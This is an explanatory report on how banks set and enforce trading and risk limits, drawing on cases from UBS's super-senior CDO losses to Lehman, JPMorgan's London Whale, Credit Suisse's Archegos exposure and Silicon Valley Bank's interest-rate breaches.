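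JPMorgan now had six exceptions in nine months, which automatically raised its capital multiplier from 3 to 3.5. Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* gives the rise in risk-weighted assets, which are 12.5 times the capital requirement, so the extra capital was about $330 million. Global Trading instead described the increase as a Federal Reserve crackdown that forced the bank to hold billions more in capital.

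Public data do not show which desks lost money on those days, but the bank's reports show how much it relied on diversification. JPMorgan Chase (2025) reported average 10-day VaRs for five types of risk in its investment bank that added up to $634 million, while the combined VaR was $202 million. If the five risks had been uncorrelated, the normal-returns formula would give $294 million. The reported figure is lower, which implies that some of the risks offset others. With a correlation of 0.2 between each pair, the formula would give $387 million, nearly twice the reported VaR.

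A year later, the sum of the separate VaRs had fallen to $489 million, but JPMorgan Chase (2026) reported a slightly higher combined VaR of $210 million. The combined VaR rose because the risks offset one another less, even though each had fallen or stayed the same. The bank had no exceptions that quarter, and its multiplier was back at 3.

### Few crises, and different ones

Four episodes in 27 years are too few to estimate how closely desks' losses will coincide in the next one. In 1998 the losses were mainly on interest-rate positions, in 2007 they began with mortgages, and in 2020 credit was the largest source. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the banks most at risk of exceptions were European ones with large Russian derivatives exposures, according to FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR*. A bank that prepared only for a repeat of the previous crisis would have prepared for the wrong pairs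 of desks each time.

Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes from the financial crisis that exceptions also cannot predict bank failure or distress. A count of exceptions gives a loss just above the VaR the same weight as one several times larger, and it omits positions outside the bank's trading VaR.

### Limits that allow for joint losses

A bank can avoid estimating correlations by assuming that all its desks lose money together. If the board will accept a $1 billion loss in a specified crash, the bank can give each of its four desks a stress limit of $250 million. Desks must then hold smaller positions on ordinary days, and losses may still exceed $1 billion if the actual crash differs from the scenario.

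The Federal Reserve published a severe scenario for its bank stress tests in February 2020, just before the crash. Abboud and colleagues' comparison shows that the scenario was milder than the crash in some markets and harsher in others. The extra yield on five-year municipal bonds rose by 2.15 percentage points in the crash, against 0.28 in the scenario. Gold gained 11% in the scenario but at one point fell 12.5% in reality, so a desk that owned gold as a hedge would have looked safer than it was. The cost of insuring highly rated companies' debt rose 247% in reality, less than the scenario's 433%. Using several different scenarios would have helped, though probably few people would have thought of all these moves.

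Another option is to calculate VaR from a past crisis. JPMorgan's stressed VaR, which uses a year of severe market stress, was about twice its ordinary VaR in mid-2025. If the limit stayed the same, desks could hold only about half as much. But stressed VaR does not jump when markets become volatile, so it is less likely to force desks to sell at the worst time. Losses on JPMorgan's two exceptions that quarter were at most about 150% of VaR, so a measure twice as large would have covered them. It would not have covered a late-2024 loss of 262% of VaR, reported in Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*, assuming stressed VaR was also about twice ordinary VaR then. Before 2020 banks almost always used 2008 as the stressed period, but in 2020 some markets moved further than they had in 2008.

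A bank can also ignore some or all of the diversification benefit when it sets desk limits. The middle row of the table applies the regulators' half-and-half capital formula to the four desks' limits.

| Diversification the bank counts | Limit per desk | Firm VaR at correlation 0.2 | At 0.8 | At 0.8 with doubled volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $39.5m | $100m | $146m | $292m |
| Half | $30.6m | $77m | $113m | $226m |
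| None | $25.0m | $63m | $92m | $184m |

Assuming no diversification between desks when setting their limits protects the firm against any rise in correlation, but not against higher volatility. It also leaves more than a third of the firm's VaR limit unused in normal times. No crisis provides a clean test of this approach, because outsiders cannot see how much diversification each bank assumed in its desk limits.

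Gross limits cap long and short positions without letting one cancel the other, which protects against hedges that fail. UBS used a narrower version for credit risk. According to its 2008 report, protection on a different but related borrower did not count towards staying within a limit. UBS still lost more than 20 billion Swiss francs that year, largely because of mortgage positions it had counted as safe, so a strict rule in one part of a bank may not protect the others.

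Gross limits are especially restrictive for market-makers, whose long and short positions mostly offset each other. A tight gross limit would stop a Treasury desk from buying bonds even when it could hedge them well. The leverage ratio has the same drawback for a whole bank.

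## Investigations of positions counted as hedged or riskless before 2008

Before 2008, several large banks owned tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities that counted little or not at all against the banks' VaR limits, because the banks considered these securities safe or fully hedged. Investigators later used internal documents and interviews to work out how this happened.

### Who loses first

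The securities were tranches, or layers, of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling bonds and selling claims on the pool. Before the crisis, many CDOs pooled the lower-rated tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which pass on payments from thousands of home loans. Losses in the pool fall on the bottom tranche first. The sizes in this example are invented.

| Tranche of a $1bn CDO | Size | Loses money once the pool has lost more than |
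|---|---|---|
| Equity, unrated | $100m | 0 |
| Middle tranches, rated BBB to AA | $150m | $100m |
| Junior AAA | $150m | $250m |
| Super-senior | $600m | $400m |

Bankers described the super-senior tranche as safer than AAA, the highest rating, because another AAA tranche had to lose everything first. GlobalCapital's *An Introduction To ABS Leveraged Super Seniors* explains that such tranches often begin to lose money only when losses go well beyond the level consistent with an AAA rating.

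The US Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, describes how a pool of mostly BBB bonds could support mostly AAA tranches. Banks and rating agencies assumed that if one mortgage bond failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time. But borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

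The structure made this mistake very expensive. Suppose each bond in the pool absorbs the losses between 4% and 6% of its own set of home loans. If a fifth of the sets lose more than 6% and the others lose less than 4%, the pool loses $200 million and the super-senior tranche loses nothing. But if every set loses 5%, each bond loses half its value, the pool loses $500 million and the super-senior tranche loses $100 million. If every set loses 6%, the whole CDO is worthless.

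### Why the position used so little of a limit

Super-senior tranches had never been through a nationwide fall in house prices, so their price history was a poor basis for estimating their VaR. Banks used the tranches' ratings to make up for this. Barnes (2010), who worked in market risk at Citigroup, testified that the bank valued its super-seniors by comparing them with similar AAA tranches that had recently come to market.

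In the earlier example, a $2 million VaR limit allowed about $86 million of shares. The same limit would allow about $8.6 billion of a tranche with a daily volatility of 0.01%.

A hedge could reduce the measured risk to zero, and UBS used two kinds. In a "NegBasis" trade, it bought protection from a bond insurer, which promised to cover the losses on a tranche. In an "AMPS" (Amplified Mortgage Portfolio) trade, it bought protection against only the first few percent of loss. For example, 2% protection on a $1 billion tranche pays at most $20 million, which covers all of a 1% fall but leaves the bank with a $280 million loss after a 30% fall.

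### UBS

UBS owned $50 billion of super-senior tranches when the crisis began in August 2007. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on its write-downs, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the causes UBS had identified.

The blog Labour and Capital (2008) quotes the shareholder report as saying that UBS's CDO desk earned fees of about 1.25–1.5% for creating CDOs from riskier mortgage bonds, or at least $12.5 million on a $1 billion deal. Few investors wanted the super-senior tranches because they paid so little interest, so UBS kept those from its own deals. It also bought $20.8 billion of them from third parties. UBS lent to its trading businesses at low rates, which left a small profit on each tranche. If that profit was 0.1% a year, the desk needed $10 billion of tranches to earn $10 million a year, so the trade was worthwhile only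 in very large amounts.

Full insurance would have taken more of this profit than AMPS protection did, which gave the desk a reason to prefer AMPS. According to the shareholder report quoted in Felix Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, the desk usually bought protection on 2–4% of a position, relied on a statistical analysis of past prices to show that this was enough, and "considered the position as fully hedged". The analysis covered five years in which such securities had low volatility, according to Euromoney's *There's only one lesson to learn from UBS*.

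When a VaR model uses data from five calm years, no simulated loss exceeds protection that covers 2% of a tranche. The hedged tranche therefore has a VaR of about zero, and the desk uses none of its limit whether it owns $1 billion or $50 billion of such tranches. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS treated the positions as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key risk reports. Senior managers saw only net positions, so $20 million of protection could remove a $1 billion tranche from the figures they received.

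UBS based its stress tests on historical statistics too, and staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, so the tests failed for much the same reason as VaR.

A cap on the face value of the tranches would not have depended on any of these assumptions, but most of UBS's business lines had no such cap. The bank approved CDO and AMPS transactions one at a time, and it began the approval process for AMPS only after the desk had the tranches, when it was difficult to refuse. A review of AMPS as a new line of business might have produced a cap, but UBS was still preparing that review in mid-2007. In March 2007 a risk committee rejected hard limits on the size of the balance sheet, under which a $50 billion holding would have counted in full whatever its rating.

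UBS's board had a conservative risk appetite, and in other areas the bank repeatedly refused requests for larger limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies. This strictness may have made products with no measured risk more attractive to managers under pressure to catch up with competitors. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher limits in 2007, so some mortgage positions did count toward VaR limits.

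UBS wrote down $18.7 billion in 2007. Super-senior tranches caused half of its losses, and about 63% of that half came from AMPS trades, which were partly protected. These trades therefore lost roughly $5.9 billion, almost a third of the total. By mid-2008 the write-downs had reached $42.8 billion. Super-seniors accounted for $21.7 billion of that, or 43% of the $50 billion in super-seniors that UBS had owned.

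Other UBS businesses lost money on related securities. An in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, accounted for about 22% of the write-downs to mid-2008. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* attributes about 10% of the 2007 write-downs to the currency and cash desk, which had invested the bank's spare cash in highly rated bonds that it expected to sell within a month. In August 2007 UBS as a whole had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of long positions in US mortgages and 66.1 billion of short positions. Managers could not see from limits on each desk's VaR that so many desks depended on the same housing market.

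Even protection on the whole tranche was incomplete. At the end of 2008, UBS had $21.5 billion of protection from bond insurers on CDOs worth $9.2 billion, according to Risk.net's *Q4 loss of Sfr8.1 billion for UBS*. The insurers would have owed UBS about $12.3 billion if that loss in value became final, but UBS valued the protection at only $5.3 billion because it doubted that the insurers could pay.

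UBS had relied mainly on its own credit ratings of the insurers. It had not allowed for what bankers call wrong-way risk, which here meant that an insurer becomes more likely to default when the CDOs it has insured lose value. If an insurer has only a 1% chance of failing but would fail when house prices collapse, the bank loses its hedge just when it needs it.

### Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG

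Citigroup told the public on October 15, 2007 that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure, meaning exposure to loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Its board received a figure of $55 billion. In a letter to the bank's lawyer, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) asked for an explanation of the difference and listed what the larger figure contained: the same $13 billion, $16 billion of super-senior tranches, and $27 billion of liquidity guarantees and similar promises. (These add up to $56 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

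Under a liquidity guarantee, Citigroup promised to buy a CDO's short-term debt if other investors stopped buying it. Such a promise uses hardly any of the bank's money until the market fails, and then the bank has to buy the debt at a price nobody else will pay. Limits therefore have to cover what the bank has promised to buy as well as what it owns.

Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until 2007, told the inquiry that $40 billion of AAA, "zero risk paper" would not have caught his attention because the bank had a $2 trillion balance sheet, according to testimony quoted by HousingWire. The comparison with total assets is misleading because losses come out of equity. If a bank that size has equity equal to 5% of its assets, $40 billion is 40% of its equity.

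The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Merrill Lynch, one of the largest creators of CDOs, also kept or bought AAA and super-senior tranches with little or no capital behind them. Chris Ricciardi, who had run its CDO desk, told the commission that he did not track how the CDOs performed after the bank sold them. A firm that keeps the largest tranche should track performance, even if someone who only earns fees reasonably might not.

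Banks had passed much of this risk to AIG, an insurance group that sold protection on super-senior tranches. AIG began to cut back this business in 2006. Banks then kept more of the risk themselves instead of making fewer CDOs. Gary Gorton, the finance professor who had designed AIG's model for these contracts, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this seemed "kind of odd" given what he and his colleagues had concluded.

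AIG did not have to set aside capital for the protection it had sold, and in 2008 it could not meet its obligations. The US government ultimately committed more than $180 billion, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, because it feared that AIG's collapse would cause losses throughout the financial system. The rescue allowed AIG to pay the banks, so banks that had counted its protection as a complete hedge were covered, but only because of taxpayer support.

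### What firms with smaller losses did

Supervisors from five countries compared 11 large banks and securities firms in the autumn of 2007. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) concludes that some firms lost more than others mainly because they decided to keep large super-senior positions whose risks they did not understand. Several firms discovered that their total subprime exposure was larger than they had thought.

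Firms that avoided these losses shared information between businesses and looked at exposures across the whole firm. There, the people who insured mortgage bonds, created CDOs and invested spare cash would have been more likely to discover that they were all relying on house prices. These firms also questioned the values of securities that were hard to sell, updated their models' assumptions when conditions changed, and used several measures of risk. They typically controlled the size of their balance sheets more actively.

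This comparison is better evidence than a single failure because it includes firms that did well. But it covers only 11 firms, and the supervisors judged practices largely from discussions with managers after they knew who had lost money. A manager whose firm had done well could easily describe an ordinary committee meeting as a rigorous debate. The comparison also ended in December 2007, nine months before Lehman Brothers, which had raised its own limits, failed. The Senior Supervisors Group acknowledges that it finished the analysis before the turmoil was over.

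### Four errors and the limits that address them

These firms' holdings differed, but their mistakes overlapped. For each one there is a fairly simple limit that would have made the position visible.

| Error | Example | Limit that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Netting a position against an imperfect hedge | UBS counted 2–4% protection as a full hedge | Cap on face value before hedges |
| Ignoring the hedge provider's own default | UBS's protection from bond insurers | Cap on protection from one insurer or type of insurer, and a stress test in which it fails |
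| Treating a rating as a measure of loss | Citigroup's "zero risk paper" | Stress limit based on losses on the home loans |
| Leaving a product outside the limits | UBS's hedged tranches, which had no VaR and usually no cap | Rule that a desk may not trade a new product until it has a limit |

The third error is easy to make because a rating is a useful guide to how likely a bond is to default. But it is a poor guide to how far the bond's price could fall before any default, or whether other bonds would fall with it. A hundred super-senior tranches might have the same AAA rating as a hundred bonds from different governments and industries, but the tranches all depend on US house prices.

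UBS kept its super-seniors as long-term investments, so the usual objection to caps on face value, that they hamper market-makers, is weak here. Choosing the size of the cap is a harder problem. Managers who believed the tranches were almost riskless might have set it at $100 billion, which would have restrained nobody. Even so, someone would have had to propose and defend that number to people who had not known the desk owned $50 billion.

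### Did everyone believe it?

Thomas Maheras, who had helped run Citigroup's investment bank, told the US inquiry that almost everyone in the industry had thought super-seniors were among the safest securities available, and that it was hard to get back to how people thought before the crisis (Maheras, 2010). The Swiss Federal Banking Commission largely accepts this defence for UBS. It says that "virtually all the other market players" made the same errors and that supervisors also missed the danger. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk staff had seen the danger and ignored it. UBS bought more super-seniors in the second quarter of 2007, which people expecting a collapse would be unlikely to have done.

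But not everyone shared this belief. According to the same Swiss investigation, some competitors had begun reducing their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own analysts published signs of trouble in subprime mortgages, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA CDOs could lose value suddenly as the tranches below them disappeared. The committee ordered a study of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Richard Bowen says he warned Citigroup's risk team about bad loans in 2006, according to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*.

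The defence is strongest for the forecast, because rating agencies, investors and regulators also missed the nationwide housing collapse. It is much weaker for the limits. Without predicting house prices, a bank could have added up how much it owned and seen that 2% protection covers only 2% of a position. Limits are most useful when a firm's forecast is wrong, so the fact that others shared the forecast is a poor reason for not setting a limit.

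Investigators have a similar problem, because once they know which product failed, the warnings about it stand out from hundreds of others that came to nothing. The Swiss report, written with the same hindsight, calls UBS's lack of balance-sheet limits a legitimate business judgement, yet finds that the bank's failure to limit its super-seniors and related positions broke the legal requirement of proper business conduct.

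The people who supplied the evidence also had interests to protect. UBS's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying report with outside lawyers and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. They did not try to establish which managers were responsible or how much each cause had contributed. In 2010 a law professor advised UBS that it had sufficient grounds to sue former directors or officers but supported its decision not to, as The D&O Diary's *UBS Will Take No Action Against Former Company Officials* (2010) reports. No court therefore tested the bank's account in a suit by UBS against them. Supervisors had missed the same risks, so they also had a reason to emphasise managers' failures over their own. The figures for positions and hedges are more reliable than later accounts of what people had believed.

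## Investigations of breaches that were reported and tolerated

UBS's hedged mortgage tranches used almost none of the bank's limits, so risk staff had little to report. At Lehman Brothers, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, measured risk far exceeded the limits and staff reported the breaches, but managers kept the positions or let them grow. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank did much the same with a limit on the bank's treasury, the department that manages its deposits and long-term investments.

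### Lehman Brothers, 2006–2008

The US investment bank Lehman Brothers had a firm-wide "risk appetite limit" that combined several kinds of risk in one figure. It represented how much Lehman could lose in a year and still earn an acceptable profit. Limits on single businesses were fairly soft, but a breach of the firm-wide limit went to a committee of top executives. Lehman told regulators and rating agencies that the firm-wide limit was a meaningful control.

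In 2006 Lehman began investing much more of its own money in commercial property, loans to heavily indebted companies and stakes in private businesses. To make room, executives raised the firm-wide limit for 2007 from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have given a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

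Lehman used up the new limit within a few months. In May 2007 it agreed to help finance the purchase of Archstone, a property company, and committed $2.3 billion to a stake it hoped to sell to other investors. It left this stake out of its risk calculation until August, although including it would have shown a breach immediately. After adding it, Lehman stayed above the limit for several more months, then raised the limit again. By December 2007 the limit was $4.0 billion, after three increases in about a year.

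Anton Valukas, who investigated Lehman's failure for the bankruptcy court, found that the firm "repeatedly exceeded its own internal risk limits and controls", as CNNMoney (2010) reported. Lehman had also stopped enforcing its limit on the size of any single loan to a heavily indebted company. Because Lehman had less equity than its competitors, its limit was lower and it had missed large deals. More senior executives overruled Antoncic and the head of the credit business, who wanted to keep the limit. Lehman eventually exceeded its concentration limits by 70% in commercial property and by 100% in loans to heavily indebted companies.

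The stress tests did not reveal the danger because they left out commercial property and private equity, which Lehman owned little of when it designed the tests. Until late 2007 they also left out, apparently by mistake, loans that Lehman had promised but not yet made. In 2008, risk staff tried including the property and private equity investments. One test showed a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from assets that the regular tests left out. Another showed $13.4 billion, with $10.9 billion from those assets. The regular tests had therefore covered only about a fifth of the possible loss. Nobody showed the new results to senior managers.

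Senior executives knew about the breaches and decided how to respond. They told the board that Lehman was taking more risk and had exceeded its firm-wide limit, but did not fully explain by how much or for how long. Several directors told Valukas they would have wanted to know more, though they might not have acted on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervised Lehman, knew that the stress tests excluded some investments.

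Lehman's holdings of hard-to-sell assets doubled from $87 billion in late 2006 to $175 billion in early 2008. It filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, after its share price had fallen 95%. The breaches contributed to the collapse, as did Lehman's dependence on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. A firm funded this way has a particularly strong reason to limit assets it cannot sell quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Lehman’s collapse was all its own fault* quotes a 2007 e-mail in which an executive reminded a colleague that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

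Valukas found no good grounds for suing Lehman's officers or directors over its risk management. The limits were internal rules, and US law gives managers wide freedom to make bad business decisions. Most witnesses thought executives could respond to a breach of the firm-wide limit by allowing a temporary excess or raising the limit, though one thought they had to cut risk. The board had also heard about the first increase, to $3.3 billion, and supported the growth strategy behind it. That increase was a decision to take more risk, but the last one came after months above the limit and is much harder to defend as a fresh decision about how much Lehman could afford to lose.

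### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. At the end of 2011 it managed about $350 billion of mostly safe bonds, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014). A few traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that insure against companies' defaults. JPMorgan intended the portfolio as partial protection for its own loans and bonds.

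In December 2011 senior managers told the CIO to shrink the derivatives portfolio to reduce the bank's capital requirement. They also wanted the traders to keep trading costs low and preserve the chance of profiting from corporate bankruptcies. The traders tried to do all this by buying more protection on risky companies and selling more on safer ones, which paid for some of the premiums. The portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt insured, tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

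The CIO had limits on VaR, sensitivity to credit spreads and losses in stress scenarios, but these covered larger parts of its business, not the derivatives portfolio alone. A simple cap on that portfolio's size, for example $75 billion, would have forced a decision when the portfolio had grown by half.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and warning levels from January to April 2012. That is about four per trading day, so the total presumably counts long breaches many times. Bank executives, CIO managers, risk staff and traders received reports of the breaches. JPMorgan's main bank supervisor, the OCC, also received risk reports but did not investigate the breaches at the time.

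In January the CIO exceeded its own VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit. As the bank's written policy allowed, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, agreed by e-mail to raise the bank-wide limit temporarily from $125 million to $140 million. Before the increase expired, the CIO adopted a new VaR model that cut its measured VaR from about $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, although the traders had not reduced their positions. Zeissler and colleagues explain that JPMorgan later found formula and operational errors in the new model and went back to the old one.

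Other breaches continued. By April the CIO's sensitivity to credit spreads was more than 1,000% above one of its limits. Staff argued that this measure was misleading because it added up different kinds of credit exposure too crudely. In February a separate model, used to calculate capital, estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in an extremely bad year, but the CIO's head of market risk thought the results looked like "garbage".

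The portfolio was also losing money, and the traders were under pressure to report smaller losses. They valued contracts at either the price at which dealers would buy or the price at which they would sell, whichever was more favourable, instead of halfway between the two. If dealers would buy a contract at $98 and sell it at $100, a trader who owned it could report a value of $100 instead of $99. These differences add up on a large portfolio, and JPMorgan later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

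Managers did enforce one limit, which capped the loss the CIO would suffer if every credit spread widened by a tenth, for example from 2% to 2.2%. The CIO breached it on March 22. Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, found out the next day and ordered the traders to stop trading. But they still had the positions, which were too large to sell quickly, and other investors knew about them and traded against the bank. The loss was a little over $1 billion by mid-April and $6.2 billion by December. JPMorgan also paid $1.02 billion in penalties. An order to stop trading would have been far more useful in January, when the portfolio was much smaller.

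### Credit Suisse and Archegos, 2020–2021

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Much of its business with Credit Suisse consisted of swaps, contracts that gave Archegos the gains and losses on shares it did not own. Credit Suisse could hedge a swap by buying the shares itself. If the price fell, Archegos owed the bank the difference. If Archegos could not pay, the bank would be left with shares that had lost value and only Archegos's deposit, called margin, to cover the loss.

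Credit Suisse set two limits on its possible losses from Archegos, according to the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of its directors. The first was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of cases. The second was a $250 million limit on scenario exposure, an estimate of the loss in a specified market fall.

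Archegos had kept its swaps within the first limit while its margin averaged 20% of the value of its positions. In 2019 it asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut Archegos's standard margin to 7.5%. The margin was also a fixed sum, so the $7.5 million held against a $100 million position would cover only 3.75% of it if the shares doubled in value. Archegos's exposure could therefore rise because its bets were succeeding.

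| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit | Limit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200m | $20m | Over 1,000% |
| July 22, 2020 | Scenario exposure | $828m | $250m | 331% |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530m | $20m | About 2,600% |

From July 2020 until it defaulted in March 2021, Archegos exceeded its scenario limit in almost every week.

Risk staff and managers in the business knew about these breaches, but many of them distrusted the potential exposure figures, which Credit Suisse had calculated differently for all clients since January 2020. In August the business also argued that the scenario, a severe crash, was too harsh a test because Archegos owned shares in large companies and the bank could end the swaps at a day's notice. Risk staff agreed to use a milder scenario called "Bad Week", but exposure was still almost twice the limit.

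Credit Suisse was also moving its swaps from one British subsidiary to another, mainly to close down the first, but the second also had a larger appetite for scenario losses. During the move, a senior risk officer approved a temporary increase in the first subsidiary's appetite to accommodate Archegos. After the transfer in December, Archegos immediately exceeded the second subsidiary's $800 million appetite as well.

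In early 2021 risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating, which would normally be a reason to reduce its limits. Instead, they doubled its scenario limit to $500 million and raised its potential exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance for clients with the new rating was at most $10 million.

A committee of senior investment bank managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for ending the breaches, and did not discuss it again until March 8, 2021. By then Archegos had about $20 billion of positions in the swap business, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client. The bank's existing rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading would have required about $3 billion more margin on the swaps. The business had proposed a less strict version that would have required $1.3 billion. The committee decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos made no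 progress on that proposal within about a week.

Archegos ignored the proposal. Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to Archegos between March 11 and 19, and from March 12 let it add $1.48 billion of net long positions. When the shares fell later that month, Archegos could not pay what it owed. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on March 24, two days before the bank declared it in default. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

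Credit Suisse attributes the loss to people who failed to act on information they had, and found no fraud or ill intent by its staff. It says acting was difficult partly because the business feared that Archegos would move to another bank if asked for much more margin. The person responsible for managing clients' risk within the business had been in sales and had worked with Archegos for years. A risk analyst warned his supervisor that this team was too weak to challenge clients, but more senior risk managers did not press the matter urgently.

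A bank's own inquiry has limits as evidence. Risk.net's *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that law firms have a conflict of interest when they investigate the banks that hire them. It found no sign that the firm investigating Credit Suisse had softened its conclusions, but criticised the firm's report for not mentioning a senior committee that should have passed risk information to the executive board. In 2023 British and US regulators found that New York staff had been responsible for managing the Archegos swaps, and both sharply criticised how Credit Suisse had run the business. Their findings make the basic account of tolerated breaches more convincing, but leave some doubt about which senior people should have known.

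### Silicon Valley Bank, 2017–2023

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank set a limit on how much its economic value of equity could fall if rates rose. Economic value of equity is the estimated present value of a bank's assets minus that of its deposits and other debts.

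The result depends heavily on how long depositors leave their money in the bank. In this invented example, a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and a limit of 30% on the fall in its equity value. The bonds lose 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise.

| Assumed fall in value of deposits per point | Loss on bonds if rates rise by two points | Offset from deposits | Fall in $10bn equity value |
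|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.0bn | $3.6bn | 44% |
| 3% | $8.0bn | $5.4bn | 26% |

When rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank because the present value of what it owes on them falls. The longer the deposits stay, the larger this benefit. The bank in the example moves from a large breach to compliance by assuming that depositors will stay longer, without selling any bonds.

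The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank had breached its interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank changed its model to assume that deposits would last longer, which lowered its measured risk without reducing its actual risk. It also removed hedges against rising rates, because managers were more concerned about short-term profits and falling rates.

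Bank managers knew about the breaches. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling about $21 billion of securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

The interest-rate losses caused the bank to fail because so many depositors left at once. Most had balances above the insured maximum, so they had good reason to leave when others did. A bank with more loyal depositors might have survived similar losses on its bonds. The assumption the bank changed was therefore the one that mattered most.

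Because this was a treasury limit, managers could tolerate a breach for longer than they could on a trading desk, which normally reports changes in the value of its positions every day. Silicon Valley Bank could leave falling prices on many of its bonds out of its profits as long as it planned to hold them until they matured, so managers had no obvious trading loss to explain.

### Removing a breach without cutting risk

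Managers at the four firms made breaches disappear or let them persist in several ways, most of which would have been visible in records at the time.

| What gave way | Examples | What a reviewer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Lehman repeatedly raised its firm-wide limit; JPMorgan raised its VaR limit temporarily; Credit Suisse doubled Archegos's scenario limit | The limit rose while risk was near or above it |
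| Measure | JPMorgan changed its VaR model; Silicon Valley Bank assumed longer-lasting deposits; Lehman left out its Archstone stake | Measured risk fell or stayed low without a matching cut in positions |
| Scenario | Credit Suisse replaced a severe crash with a bad week | The client with a breach received a milder test |
| Entity | Credit Suisse moved Archegos's swaps to a subsidiary with a larger appetite | Risk fell in one subsidiary and rose in another |
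| Deadline | Credit Suisse's committee set no date for ending the breaches; Silicon Valley Bank breached its limits on and off for years | The same breach appeared in report after report |

Raising a limit is the easiest of these changes to detect, and it leaves a record that somebody accepted more risk. That record allowed the Boston Fed researchers who studied credit-card limits to count the increases. A new model is harder to judge because a director may see only that limit use has fallen from 110% to 55%. If reports showed the old and new measures side by side for several months, the director would see that the positions had not changed.

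Moving a position to another subsidiary can be legitimate if that subsidiary has more capital to absorb a loss. But if the parent company would have to rescue either subsidiary, the move doesn't change the group's risk. The group therefore needs its own limit on total exposure to the client, because a transfer between subsidiaries doesn't change that total.

### When the measure really is wrong

Some breaches do reflect bad measures. Banks often overstated their VaRs in calm years, so JPMorgan's analysts could reasonably have believed that the CIO's old model was too cautious. A simple sum of sensitivities to credit spreads can also mislead, because the spreads of risky companies usually move more than those of safe ones. And nobody can know exactly how long depositors will stay. If a bank forced people to sell whenever a faulty number exceeded a limit, it would waste money, and they would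 soon stop trusting any of its limits.

A reviewer can ask how wrong the measure would have to be to explain the breach. Archegos's potential exposure was about 26 times its limit in August 2020. Even if the new calculation had overstated the risk tenfold, the true figure would have been $53 million, still more than twice the limit. Doubts about the calculation were a reason to correct it, but an error in it could not plausibly explain the breach.

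Simpler measures can also help resolve a dispute over a risk model. By September 2020, about three-quarters of Archegos's $9.5 billion of positions were bets on rising prices. Four positions were each as large as two to four days of normal trading in the shares, so selling them quickly would probably have lowered the share prices. None of these facts depended on the disputed model. At JPMorgan, the derivatives portfolio was tripling in size while staff argued about how to measure its risk.

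A bank should test a new VaR model on past data before it replaces the old one. Suppose the old 95% VaR is correct and the new model halves it. If results are normally distributed, losses would exceed the new VaR on about 21% of days instead of 5%. Over 250 days, the bank would expect about 51 exceptions instead of 12 or 13. A backtest of the current positions against last year's prices would clearly show a difference that large, provided that year included the kinds of price moves that could cause losses on those positions.

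Who proposed the change, and when, is weaker evidence, because a breach can draw attention to a real error that nobody had fixed. But people who want to keep a position search for errors that overstate its risk and have little reason to look for errors that understate it. The person who checks the new model should therefore look for both kinds of error and not report to the business that benefits.

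While that review is under way, the bank can forbid new trades that increase the risk. Such a ban does relatively little harm if the measure turns out to be wrong, and it avoids a forced sale. It would have stopped JPMorgan's portfolio from growing in February and March 2012. It would have helped Credit Suisse less unless the bank had also demanded more margin, because Archegos's exposure grew partly through rising share prices.

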